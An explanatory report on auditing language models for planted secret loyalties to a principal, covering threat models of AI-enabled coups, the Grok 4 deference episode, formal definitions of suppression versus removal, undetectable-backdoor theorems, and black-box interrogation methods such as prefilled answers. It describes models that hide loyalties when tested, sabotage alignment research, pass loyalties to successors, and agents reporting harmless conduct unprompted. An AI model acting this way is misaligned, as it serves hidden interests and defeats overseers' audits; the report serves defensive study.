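# Auditing AI models for secret loyalties: detection, removal and how to verify removal

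## What a secret loyalty is and how it gets into a model

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI model to advance the interests of one particular actor. Someone put it there deliberately without telling the people who operate, use or audit the model. Researchers call the actor who benefits the principal, which may be a state, a company, an executive or anyone else with the motive and means to influence the model's work. The model mostly behaves like any other assistant and deviates only when doing so would help the principal.

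This definition follows *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper with a research agenda that Joe Kwon and colleagues wrote for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The worry dates from about a year earlier, when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) asked in *AI-Enabled Coups* how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, and that has always limited what a would-be dictator can do. AI systems that replace them might not refuse. Davidson and colleagues feared systems openly loyal to a leader, and also systems that would behave "like a human spy", appearing to serve an institution while serving someone else. In their central scenario, the head of an AI company has its AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the one after it, and eventually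 a military deploys a descendant.

In April 2025, they did not think anyone could yet install a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system. Developers could then train only basic, easily discovered deception into a model, and the work would have been hard to hide from colleagues. They expected AI to replace those colleagues as AI research was automated. They left open whether detection would improve as fast as the methods for installing loyalties, but warned that outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they audit, or no access to the model's internals and training data.

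### How developers make and change a model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. It does this with billions of stored numbers, called weights, which stay the same while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes a text, so they change with every input. A dormant loyalty must be stored in the weights. It is harder to tell whether it also leaves a trace in the activations while it is dormant, and inspection of a model's internals depends heavily on whether it does.

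Training adjusts the model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts with good answers, which makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

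Fine-tuning does not have to train all the weights. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the developer freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, and the network then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 contains 131,072, less than one per cent as many. The developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into *W*. Someone who receives only the merged weights cannot simply remove the adapter.

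Auditors also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether the model is about to act on a hidden instruction. To test whether a probe or any other method works, researchers build models with a known hidden behaviour, which the papers call "model organisms". Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first model organism with a narrow secret loyalty, in this case to a politician.

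### Two dimensions of loyalty

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger the attacker defined to the model continuously assessing context. Action breadth runs from a single act the attacker specified in advance to whatever the model judges useful. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, gives examples of three of the four combinations of these extremes. The fourth, at the top left of the table, is the familiar case of a password with a fixed effect.

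| | Action fixed in advance | Action chosen by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrow activation** | A password makes a coding model insert one particular security flaw, which the principal knows how to exploit. | When the model detects that it is doing alignment research, it sabotages the work and passes the loyalty to its successor. |
| **Continuous activation** | Whenever a task would benefit the principal, the model complies with requests it would normally refuse. | The model looks for opportunities all the time and takes any step it judges unlikely to be caught. |

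Real cases can fall anywhere between these extremes. Lamerton and Roger's test models need no fixed phrase to activate. They respond when a user has extreme views that would help the politician if acted on. Their action is much narrower, since they only encourage the user to act. Banerjee worries most about loyalties with broad activation, broad action or both. As of May 2026, it was not known whether anyone could build these broad kinds with existing methods, so results from test models apply mainly to the narrow ones.

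### Backdoors, open allegiance, bias and misalignment

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce a set behaviour when a set trigger appears in the input. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour. In a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out when and how to act on it. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for this second kind, in which systems flexibly serve their true controllers. The position paper's scheme is wider and includes a backdoor that serves a principal as an extreme case. Lamerton and Roger likewise describe a spectrum with the fixed-trigger backdoor at one end.

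The wider usage suits an auditor, who cannot know in advance which kind is present. But a method that works on one kind may fail on another. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector for classifiers, computes the smallest change to the input that will force each possible output, and flags any output that needs an unusually small change. This works because a trigger is a shortcut through the network, but a model that acts on how it interprets the situation may contain no such shortcut.

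A secret loyalty must benefit somebody, and only a limited number of actors have the motive and the means to plant one. This gives an auditor fewer possibilities to check than a search for a trigger, which could be any string. Banerjee guesses that there are about 25 high-priority principals, and between 500 and 2,000 more if one counts every technical insider at the leading companies. These numbers are rough, but an auditor can work through a list of that size.

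A secret loyalty differs from a declared one in that nobody has disclosed it. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a president orders that AI systems across the executive branch put presidential directives first. That could be very dangerous, but journalists, courts and voters can see it and object. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with declared loyalties, such as those a developer writes into its published specification for a model. Because the same behaviour can reflect either a declared or a secret loyalty, an auditor has to know what the developer has said as well as what the model does.

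Ordinary bias is harder to distinguish from secret loyalty. A model may favour a party or a company because its training text does. According to the essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a loyal model promotes something *because* the principal wants it. A model that favours animal welfare for its own sake is not loyal to a principal who happens to share the concern. So if the principal changed position, a loyal model should change too, while a merely biased one should not. This test is less useful for a cruder loyalty that the essay also describes, in which the model flatters the principal or trusts the principal's word too readily. From outside, that looks just like bias, and only evidence of how it got into the model could distinguish the two.

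Accidental misalignment is the case in which a model acquires aims its developers did not intend, and nobody planted them. The essay separates the origin of a hidden aim from its content, which yields four cases:

- An employee tampers with training data to make the model loyal to that employee.
- An extremist poisons pretraining data to spread an ideology.
- A badly designed reward leads a model to become loyal to the chief executive by accident.
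- A model acquires a drive for self-preservation during reinforcement learning.

Only the first is a secret loyalty in the sense used here.

Because people plant secret loyalties deliberately, defenders have some advantages. An attacker has to interfere with training and may leave traces in logs, data or weights. The threat of punishment can also deter an attacker, but not a training algorithm that produces misalignment by accident. Banerjee adds that one principal is unlikely to have compromised every leading company, so models from different companies can check one another. He concludes that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment.

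The comparison looks less favourable, though, for someone who has to judge whether a loyalty is gone. As the essay notes, an attacker who knows which audits a model will face can rework the model until it passes. Banerjee argues that an attacker who plants a loyalty before training has finished needs one that the remaining training will not remove. An auditor may therefore face a loyalty already selected for passing tests and surviving further training.

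### Is a loyalty more than a persona with a switch?

In a February 2026 post on how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats, Kwon argued that a loyalty should take more training data to install, because the model must learn who the principal is, what would serve the principal's interests, and how to apply this in new situations.

A reader replied that the model has already learned most of this in pretraining. Someone can tell a capable model in its prompt that it secretly serves the Chinese Communist Party and should act when a certain flower comes up unexpectedly. The model needs no extra training to identify the party, its aims or how a covert sympathiser would behave, because pretraining text contains many propagandists, advertisers and employees with divided allegiances. On this view, the attacker only has to train a switch that changes the model's persona. The reader pointed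 to an experiment in which Owain Evans's team fine-tuned a model to answer as Adolf Hitler only when the prompt asked for a particular format. The model identified the character from biographical details.

Kwon conceded the point about knowledge but not the one about motivation. Kwon argued that playing a familiar figure on cue is very different from reasoning strategically for a principal in situations the training data never covered, and still expected the disposition to reason this way to be harder to instil through data alone. The reader thought the two were about equally complex and suggested that someone test this by running the training.

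Lamerton and Roger found that their narrow loyalty took hold much more slowly than a fixed-trigger backdoor trained under matched conditions. The backdoor worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 samples. With a training set of about 60,000 conversations, the loyalty appeared in roughly 70% of the new conversations meant to activate it. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. This supports Kwon's view of how much training a loyalty needs, but it does not refute the persona account, because they compared the loyalty with a fixed trigger and not with a persona. The model also had to learn to tell one politician from similar ones and one sort of user from another, which could take a lot of training whatever mechanism underlies the loyalty.

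The dispute matters for removal. If a loyalty is mostly a switch, disabling the switch leaves the disloyal character in what the model learned from ordinary text, and a little training might reconnect the two. If the loyalty is a goal the model pursues all the time, auditors may have more to find. Kwon expects such a model to weigh its opportunities even in conversations where it does nothing, which might show in its activations. Neither prediction has been settled for the broad loyalties that worry people most.

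### Where a loyalty can enter, and who could put it there

The pretraining data is the entry point most exposed to outsiders, since much of it comes from the open web. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that around 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights). A secret loyalty may need far more. Fine-tuning data is smaller and shapes the finished assistant more directly. An attacker could also corrupt the scores used in reinforcement learning. Someone with access to the stored model could change its weights directly and leave no trace in the training data. A clean dataset is therefore good evidence only if the auditor also knows that the weights came from that dataset and that nobody altered them afterwards.

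Davidson and colleagues consider an executive at a leading AI company the most likely culprit, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Banerjee also ranks company leaders first, together with states with covert insiders. Leaders can reach the training infrastructure and get around security rules, and they will be among the last people automation replaces. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* adds a misaligned AI system, acting alone or with people, to the list of possible attackers. If a company's leaders are suspects, its assurance that a loyalty is gone deserves little trust without evidence that others can check.

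### The Grok 4 episode

The closest case to a secret loyalty that the position paper reports in a deployed model involves Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, though nobody is shown to have intended this. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt. When he asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The behaviour was inconsistent, and another user reported that the same question led the model to search for Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom *one should* support, the model gave a long comparison of arguments.

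Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok 4's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, which the model repeated on request. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked to Musk for an opinion. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, Kellogg, a software specialist, said the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok" but could not say how that had happened. There was little on record to consult because, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*,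 xAI had released the model without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a leading model.

On this evidence, Grok 4 had an undisclosed deference to one man, but there is no sign that anyone intended it. The deference was also easy to find, since the searches appeared in the reasoning that the model showed to users. A planted loyalty would presumably not be so visible.

xAI's first remedy was a new line in the system prompt, which told the model to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An instruction of that kind can stop a behaviour while leaving untouched the weights that produced it. xAI seems to have seen the difference: according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), the revised prompt itself noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the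 works".

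## Deciding what a claim of removal says, and which claims can be proved

xAI's promised fix to Grok 4 could have meant several things. Perhaps the model would stop searching for Musk's posts when someone asked about Israel. Perhaps it would seldom do so in ordinary use, or would become indistinguishable from a model that had never deferred to Musk. Most users would notice no difference between these outcomes. An auditor has to know which one the developer is claiming, because they call for different evidence and some are much harder to prove than others.

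### The loyalty effect

Any version of the claim needs a measure of loyalty. Let *A* be the suspected principal, *B* a matched control such as another politician of similar standing, and *c* an activation condition. The loyalty effect is

*L*(*c*) = Pr(the model acts for *A* | *c*) − Pr(the model acts for *B* | *c*)

An auditor estimates the loyalty effect by running conversations that meet *c* and could benefit *A*, then running matching ones with *B* in *A*'s place. The auditor scores both sets by the same rule and subtracts the rate for *B* from the rate for *A*. For Lamerton and Roger's test model with 7 billion weights, the rate was 69.5% for the principal and zero for other politicians, so the loyalty effect was 69.5 percentage points.

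The rate for *A* alone can be misleading. When Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor both the principal and the condition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had not been trained to have a loyalty gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of the audits.

A badly chosen control causes the opposite error. One version of the 7-billion-weight model, trained without counterexamples, acted for its principal in 77% of conversations and for other politicians in 19%. Its loyalty effect was therefore only 58 points, even though it served the principal more often than the main model did. When it acted for other politicians, they tended to be ones who resembled the principal, as if the model had become loyal to a category. An auditor who chose *B* from that category would measure too small an effect, and might find none. Using several controls and reporting both rates as well as the difference is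 safer.

### Five claims

Let *L*(*x*) be the effect in a single conversation *x*. An auditor can estimate it by running the conversation many times with each name. Let τ be the largest effect the auditor will tolerate. τ should be slightly above zero, because even a model with no secret loyalty may treat *A* and *B* a little differently as a result of its pretraining data.

| Claim | What must be true of the treated model |
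| --- | --- |
| Known condition | *L*(*c*₀) ≤ τ, where *c*₀ is the activation condition the defender knows about. |
| Average rate | The average of *L*(*x*) over conversations drawn from a stated distribution *D* is at most τ. |
| Every input | *L*(*x*) ≤ τ for every conversation *x* in a stated class *X*. |
| Further training | *L*(*x*) ≤ τ for every *x* in *X*, and this stays true after any course of training within a stated budget. |
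| Clean equivalence | For any test whatever, including any test of *L*, the chance that the treated model passes is within ε of the chance that a model from untampered training passes. |

Each claim is stronger than the last only if the auditor sets the terms sensibly. Suppose *c*₀ occurs in one conversation in a thousand under *D*. An effect of 70 points under *c*₀ then adds only 0.07 points to the average, so the average-rate claim can hold while the known-condition claim fails. The auditor therefore has to give suspicious situations far more weight in *D* than they have in ordinary traffic. The choice of prompts made a large difference when Lamerton and Roger tested their 7-billion-weight model. With hand-written prompts that named the principal and the condition, they detected the loyalty in 18% of replies, compared with 4 to 8% when they swapped in other politicians. They detected nothing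 when the prompts were written as if the auditor did not know the principal, and a developer could have cited that result as evidence of a clean model.

The further-training claim must restrict the training it covers, because anyone can teach a new loyalty to any model. Either the training budget excludes examples of the loyalty, or it allows them and the auditor tests whether the treated model learns the loyalty faster than a clean model would.

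Clean equivalence refers to a range of possible models, because random choices in training lead two honest runs to produce different weights. It also protects only against tampering. If Grok 4's deference arose by accident, as xAI's explanation implies, Grok 4 satisfied clean equivalence from the start and still looked up Musk's opinions.

We can use these distinctions to define two words that people often use loosely. Suppression means that the behaviour has stopped but can return under other inputs or after further training. Removal means that it has stopped and does not return within stated limits on the inputs and the training. A developer who has established only the known-condition or average-rate claim may only have suppressed the behaviour. The every-input claim rules out a return under other inputs in *X* but not after further training, so the further-training claim is the first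 that amounts to removal.

Published results do not always distinguish between the two. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words. Its defence first identifies the trigger, then uses it to guide 600 steps of training on 512 ordinary prompts. Across twelve groups of tests, the attack's average success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the models' general usefulness hardly changed. The paper describes this as backdoor removal, but also as "effective backdoor suppression". "Suppression" is more accurate, because the success rate measures how often the planted attack still works. This result supports the known-condition claim. A stronger claim would also need tests on other inputs and after later training.

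### A loyalty that passes one test and fails another

Suppose a defender learns that Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-weight model, whose effect was 69.5 points, activates when users openly state extreme views favourable to *A*. The defender trains it to refuse in such conversations. The figures from here on are invented. The treated model then acts for *A* in none of 200 new conversations in which users state those views, and for *B* in none of the matched conversations. *L*(*c*₀) is therefore zero, and the known-condition claim holds.

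Some users never state their views but reveal them in comments on a pamphlet they ask the model to summarise. In these conversations the treated model still encourages action for *A* 60% of the time and never for *B*, so *L*(*x*) is about 60 points. If the developer's claim covers every conversation in which the user holds such views, however they are revealed, the claim is false.

The average may hide a large effect in rare conversations. If pamphlet conversations make up one in 500 of those in *D*, and the effect is 60 points in them and zero elsewhere, the average effect is 0.12 points. The average-rate claim therefore also holds if τ is one point.

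A single conversation can refute the every-input claim, but no feasible number of clean conversations can establish it, because *X* is too large to test exhaustively. Anyone who asserts it has to argue from the model's structure or from how the model was made.

### Why a broad loyalty is harder to clear

A defender who knows the trigger and payload of a simple backdoor knows everything it can do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a defender can in principle deal with a single-word trigger by blocking the word. But a backdoor that responds to a writing style or a statistical pattern has unlimited triggers, so an attacker can produce a new one each time a defender blocks one.

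A broad loyalty creates the same difficulty with actions. Suppose a model has the goal of helping company *A* win contracts, and auditors have caught it praising *A*'s bids. The developer trains it to stop. The model can still find fault with rival bids, weaken a competitor's software or pass the preference on to a successor model that it helps to train. If the auditors score only praise, *L* drops to zero while the goal remains. "Acts for *A*" always means "does one of the things on the scoring list", and nobody knows how to write a complete list for a broad loyalty.

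A model with a goal may also avoid acting on it when it judges that someone is testing it. *L* measured on test conversations would then differ from *L* in use, even if the two sets of conversations looked alike to the auditor. Training against the observed behaviour could make this worse. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding by Hubinger and colleagues that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

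The behaviours' dependence on one goal could in principle help the defender too. A treatment that removed the goal would end them all, whereas twenty separate triggers might each need a separate repair. But a drop in one behaviour cannot show that the goal is gone, because the drop would look the same if the treatment had removed only that behaviour.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

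When behaviour tests cannot settle the matter, inspecting the weights cannot always settle it either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their scenario, a client pays an outside firm to train a classifier, and the firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

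Their first theorem concerns auditors who can only query the model. It assumes, as nearly all of cryptography must, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, any training procedure can be given a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. Without the key, even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

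The second theorem concerns auditors with full access to the weights and the training data. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in one type of network with a single hidden layer. A companion result covers another type with a single hidden layer and assumes that it is hard to find a small, tightly connected group of nodes planted in a random graph.

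Another theorem, which needs no assumption about hardness, bears on the further-training claim. Any network can be converted into another of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves completely unchanged. Fine-tuning a suspect model for a while therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is gone, though the converted network's failure to learn would look odd to anyone who tried to teach it something new. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far a backdoor that is undetectable from the weights could also be made to survive training.

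These theorems fit a loyalty triggered by a secret password much better than one that responds to situations. An undetectable backdoor can respond only to inputs that are vanishingly rare in ordinary data, because sampling would otherwise expose it. Sampling can expose a loyalty that acts in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, provided the auditor can recognise disloyal behaviour.

What can be proved also depends on the type of model. The query-only theorem covers every way of training a classifier and does not require the classifier to be small. The full-access theorem is much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the test a definition of "clean". Weights shaped by long training have no known distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*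 (2026) describes a substantial gap between the proof and modern deep networks, and says its own backdoors for such networks are only conjectured to be undetectable.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that a backdoor in a language model can be undetectable even to auditors who can read the weights, if honest developers also finish training with obfuscation, a step that scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. The required form of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

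In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that, for a class of deep networks, a dishonest trainer can produce weights whose distribution is so close to the honest one that no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. Ordinary language models learn their first layer, so the theorem does not cover them. The backdoor also differs from a loyalty in that it gives the trainer pairs of very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output.

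Their theorem nevertheless shows that a model may satisfy clean equivalence while a particular person still holds a key to it, and that no examination of the model could reveal this. The backdoored networks are statistically equivalent to honest ones, up to a small error. Honest networks of this class contain similar pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the dishonest trainer knows where the pairs are in the backdoored network.

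An auditor is better off if the loyalty could have entered only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Kaneko proved that an attacker who works this way cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The attacker's training run turns labelled examples into a model that follows the rule, so it is a method of learning the rule, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run it too. The attacker's training run will therefore fail to install any rule that is too hard to learn.

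Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Attack and reconstruction both succeeded when the secret behind the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it rested on a hard cryptographic problem. But the theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and that a quick check can tell whether the backdoor has fired. In the experiments, the backdoor made the model print one fixed sentence. An auditor of a suspected loyalty usually has no such set and needs a judge to decide whether a reply serves the principal. The theorem also does not apply if the attacker edited the weights directly or tampered with the randomness of training. Even when the defender can reconstruct the rule, the behaviour still has to be removed.

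### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance might still notice when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game over a class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks an honest function *f* from *F* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
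3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must differ from *f* on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − *k*·*d*·ε for some constant *k*, and never below one half. Here *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of *F*, a measure of the class's flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The guarantee is weak for a very flexible class. If *d* were ten billion, the defender could be confident of winning only against attackers who changed far fewer than one input in ten billion.

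If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can protect that class. The defender records the suspect function's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer. Random samples seldom include the few inputs the attacker changed, so the learned functions mostly give the original answer.

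Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once, because a hidden exception has to sit at the end of an unusually long branch. But they also proved that if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence, because an attacker can hide the exception from any efficient defender.

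Neither result settles what is possible for language models. Nobody has an efficient algorithm that provably learns everything a large network can compute, so the positive theorem does not apply. The negative theorem shows that some circuits defeat every efficient defender, but not that trained models do. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model is obscure in a looser sense.

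Step 2 is the hardest to apply to a loyalty because it picks the trigger at random, whereas somebody who plants a loyalty chooses the activation condition to suit the principal. Without the random choice, defence is impossible, since an attacker could choose the pair of functions so that either might be the honest one. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry about models that learn to deceive during training, where the trigger isn't random either. They suggest that a defender who can see the training data and process might find a trigger that is hidden in the finished model.

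### Do the 2026 results in complexity theory matter?

The impossibility theorems rest on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard, and a well-known assumption of that type was disproved in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI had announced its own refutation the day before.

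This does not affect the theorems on backdoors, because they do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert one-way functions, solve the lattice problems, find the planted group or break the obfuscation. A 3-SAT algorithm with a running time of 2 to the power *n*/log *n* would refute the hypothesis, but that running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Translating a cryptographic problem into 3-SAT may also add so many variables that the algorithm does not solve the problem any faster than existing methods.

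The new algorithms also do not give auditors a practical tool. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

If 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm, one-way functions could not exist, and the theorems that assume them would no longer apply. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof that honest and backdoored weights are close would still hold, because it does not assume that any problem is hard. That assumption is needed only to show that the trainer alone holds the key.

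### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way of cleaning a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers correctly on most inputs and wrongly on some. To compute *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The inputs are now random, so the program usually gets them right. The user repeats this several times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, without ever learning where the errors were.

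Their formal goal is close to the clean-equivalence claim. The defender first fixes a "canonical" distribution of clean models, such as the models an honest training run would produce. A cleaning procedure is secure if its output follows essentially that distribution for every suspect model that is accurate on average. The defender can check this accuracy with a modest random sample. The security guarantee does not assume that the supplier is honest or that any problem is hard to compute.

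The assumptions concern the task instead. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such procedures exist in these cases:

- The correct answers are close to a function built from a limited number of strong patterns in uniformly random yes-or-no inputs. Shallow decision trees are an example. The procedure produces an entire clean model.
- The correct answers are close to a linear function of numerical inputs drawn uniformly from a convex region. The procedure cleans one answer at a time and needs no new labelled data, but in its basic form it can multiply errors by about the number of input variables.
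- The correct answers are close to a polynomial, under similar conditions. The errors can grow much faster, roughly as the number of variables raised to the degree of the polynomial.

Some such structure is necessary. If the correct answers follow no pattern, seeing any number of them does not help predict the next, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that cleaning a model by queries then takes no less work than learning the task from scratch. An older theorem leads to the same conclusion for unrestricted data.

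Language tasks satisfy none of these conditions. Prompts are not drawn uniformly from a convex region, most have no single correct reply, and nobody has shown that good replies are a simple function of the words in the prompt. A model with a broad loyalty might also give biased replies so often that it fails the accuracy condition. Goldwasser and colleagues list wider families of tasks, and methods that read the weights, as open problems.

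A defender can always discard the suspect model and train another from honest data. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as the trivial solution, and a cleaning procedure has to use fewer resources to be worthwhile. For a language model, retraining is the only one of these methods that could deliver clean equivalence, but the defender must secure more than the data. In the single-layer networks covered by Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 theorem on full access, a dishonest trainer can run exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers.

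## Auditing by questions and behaviour tests

Retraining a language model on honest data is expensive, and few developers will do it on a vague suspicion. Most audits start with conversations, because anyone with access to the model can talk to it. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. Developers also use these tests to check a model after trying to remove a loyalty, so if the tests missed the loyalty before, they will probably miss it again.

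### How to run a behaviour test

Suppose a government department uses a model to review software, and someone suspects that the model favours one supplier. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. List the candidate principals, including suppliers, their owners, the states behind them and anyone who could have tampered with the model.
2. Write scenarios in which the model's decision would help or hurt a candidate, such as rating how serious a flaw in the candidate's software is.
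3. Copy each scenario and change only the name, so that a comparable supplier takes the candidate's place.
4. Run both versions many times, since a model's answers vary from run to run.
5. Score all the answers by the same rule, hiding the names from the scorer where possible, and compare the rates.

The comparison in step 5 gives the loyalty effect *L*. It may still reflect ordinary bias from pretraining. If the auditor can get a model of the same family that nobody has tampered with, the same conversations yield a second comparison:

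*D* = *L*(suspect model) − *L*(clean model)

Say the suspect model excuses flaws in 40% of the conversations about *A* and 15% of those about *B*, while the clean model does so in 30% and 12%. *L* is 25 points for the suspect model and 18 for the clean one, so *D* is 7 points. Most of the favouritism was therefore there before any tampering.

Changing one detail at a time can also show what triggers a behaviour. Anthropic did this in a study of AI agents that report wrongdoing at a fictional employer. Reporting fell most when the researchers took away the agent's freedom to act on its own. Some models also reported plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The original scenario alone might have suggested that these models reported conduct to prevent harm.

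### Getting a model to describe its own loyalty

In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it serves. Unlike a behaviour test, this doesn't require a guess about the principal. A model trained to conceal its loyalty will deny having one, but auditors have several ways around this. Most exploit the chat format, the markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin, because a model may have learned to hide its loyalty only when it writes as the assistant.

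- With a prefilled answer, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, ending with something like "My loyalty is to", and the model has to carry on from there.
- A prefilled scratchpad works the same way, except that the opening looks like private notes in which the model plans its reply.
- In generation without the chat format, the auditor removes the markers and has the model continue a plain piece of text.
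- With model-written user turns, the model writes the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. A model trained on conversations has learned something about the users in them, so the users it invents may resemble those who activate the loyalty.

The last of these worked on the largest of Lamerton and Roger's test models. They named the politician, asked what activated the loyalty, and then let the model write both sides of the conversation. By the third turn, the model was giving an imaginary supporter practical guidance for extreme action.

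Leading questions also produce false confessions. When Lamerton and Roger used these techniques, an AI judge flagged 106 conversations as revealing the loyalty, but they accepted only 71 after reading them. They counted a conversation only if it named the right politician, the right kind of user and the right behaviour. This rule excludes loyalties that the model makes up, but also partial clues that a human investigator would want to follow up, such as an unexplained fondness for the politician.

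### Petri, an automated auditor

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has one AI model audit another. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes in ordinary language what to test. The auditor model then plans a scenario, plays the user, and invents any tools or documents the scenario needs. It can prefill the target model's answers, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts on qualities such as deception, so that people can read the worst ones first.

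Anthropic's first trial of Petri covered 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. The company warned that so few scenarios would miss many unusual behaviours, and that the auditor model's abilities limit what the tests can find. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 seeds. Anthropic gave the tool to Meridian, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. That helps if a company's own leaders are among the suspects, but the company may still decide which tests to run and which results to publish.

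### The Lamerton and Roger audit

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published the first audit study of models known to have a secret loyalty. They used the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. Each model studied encouraged users with extreme views to act on those views for one politician's benefit.

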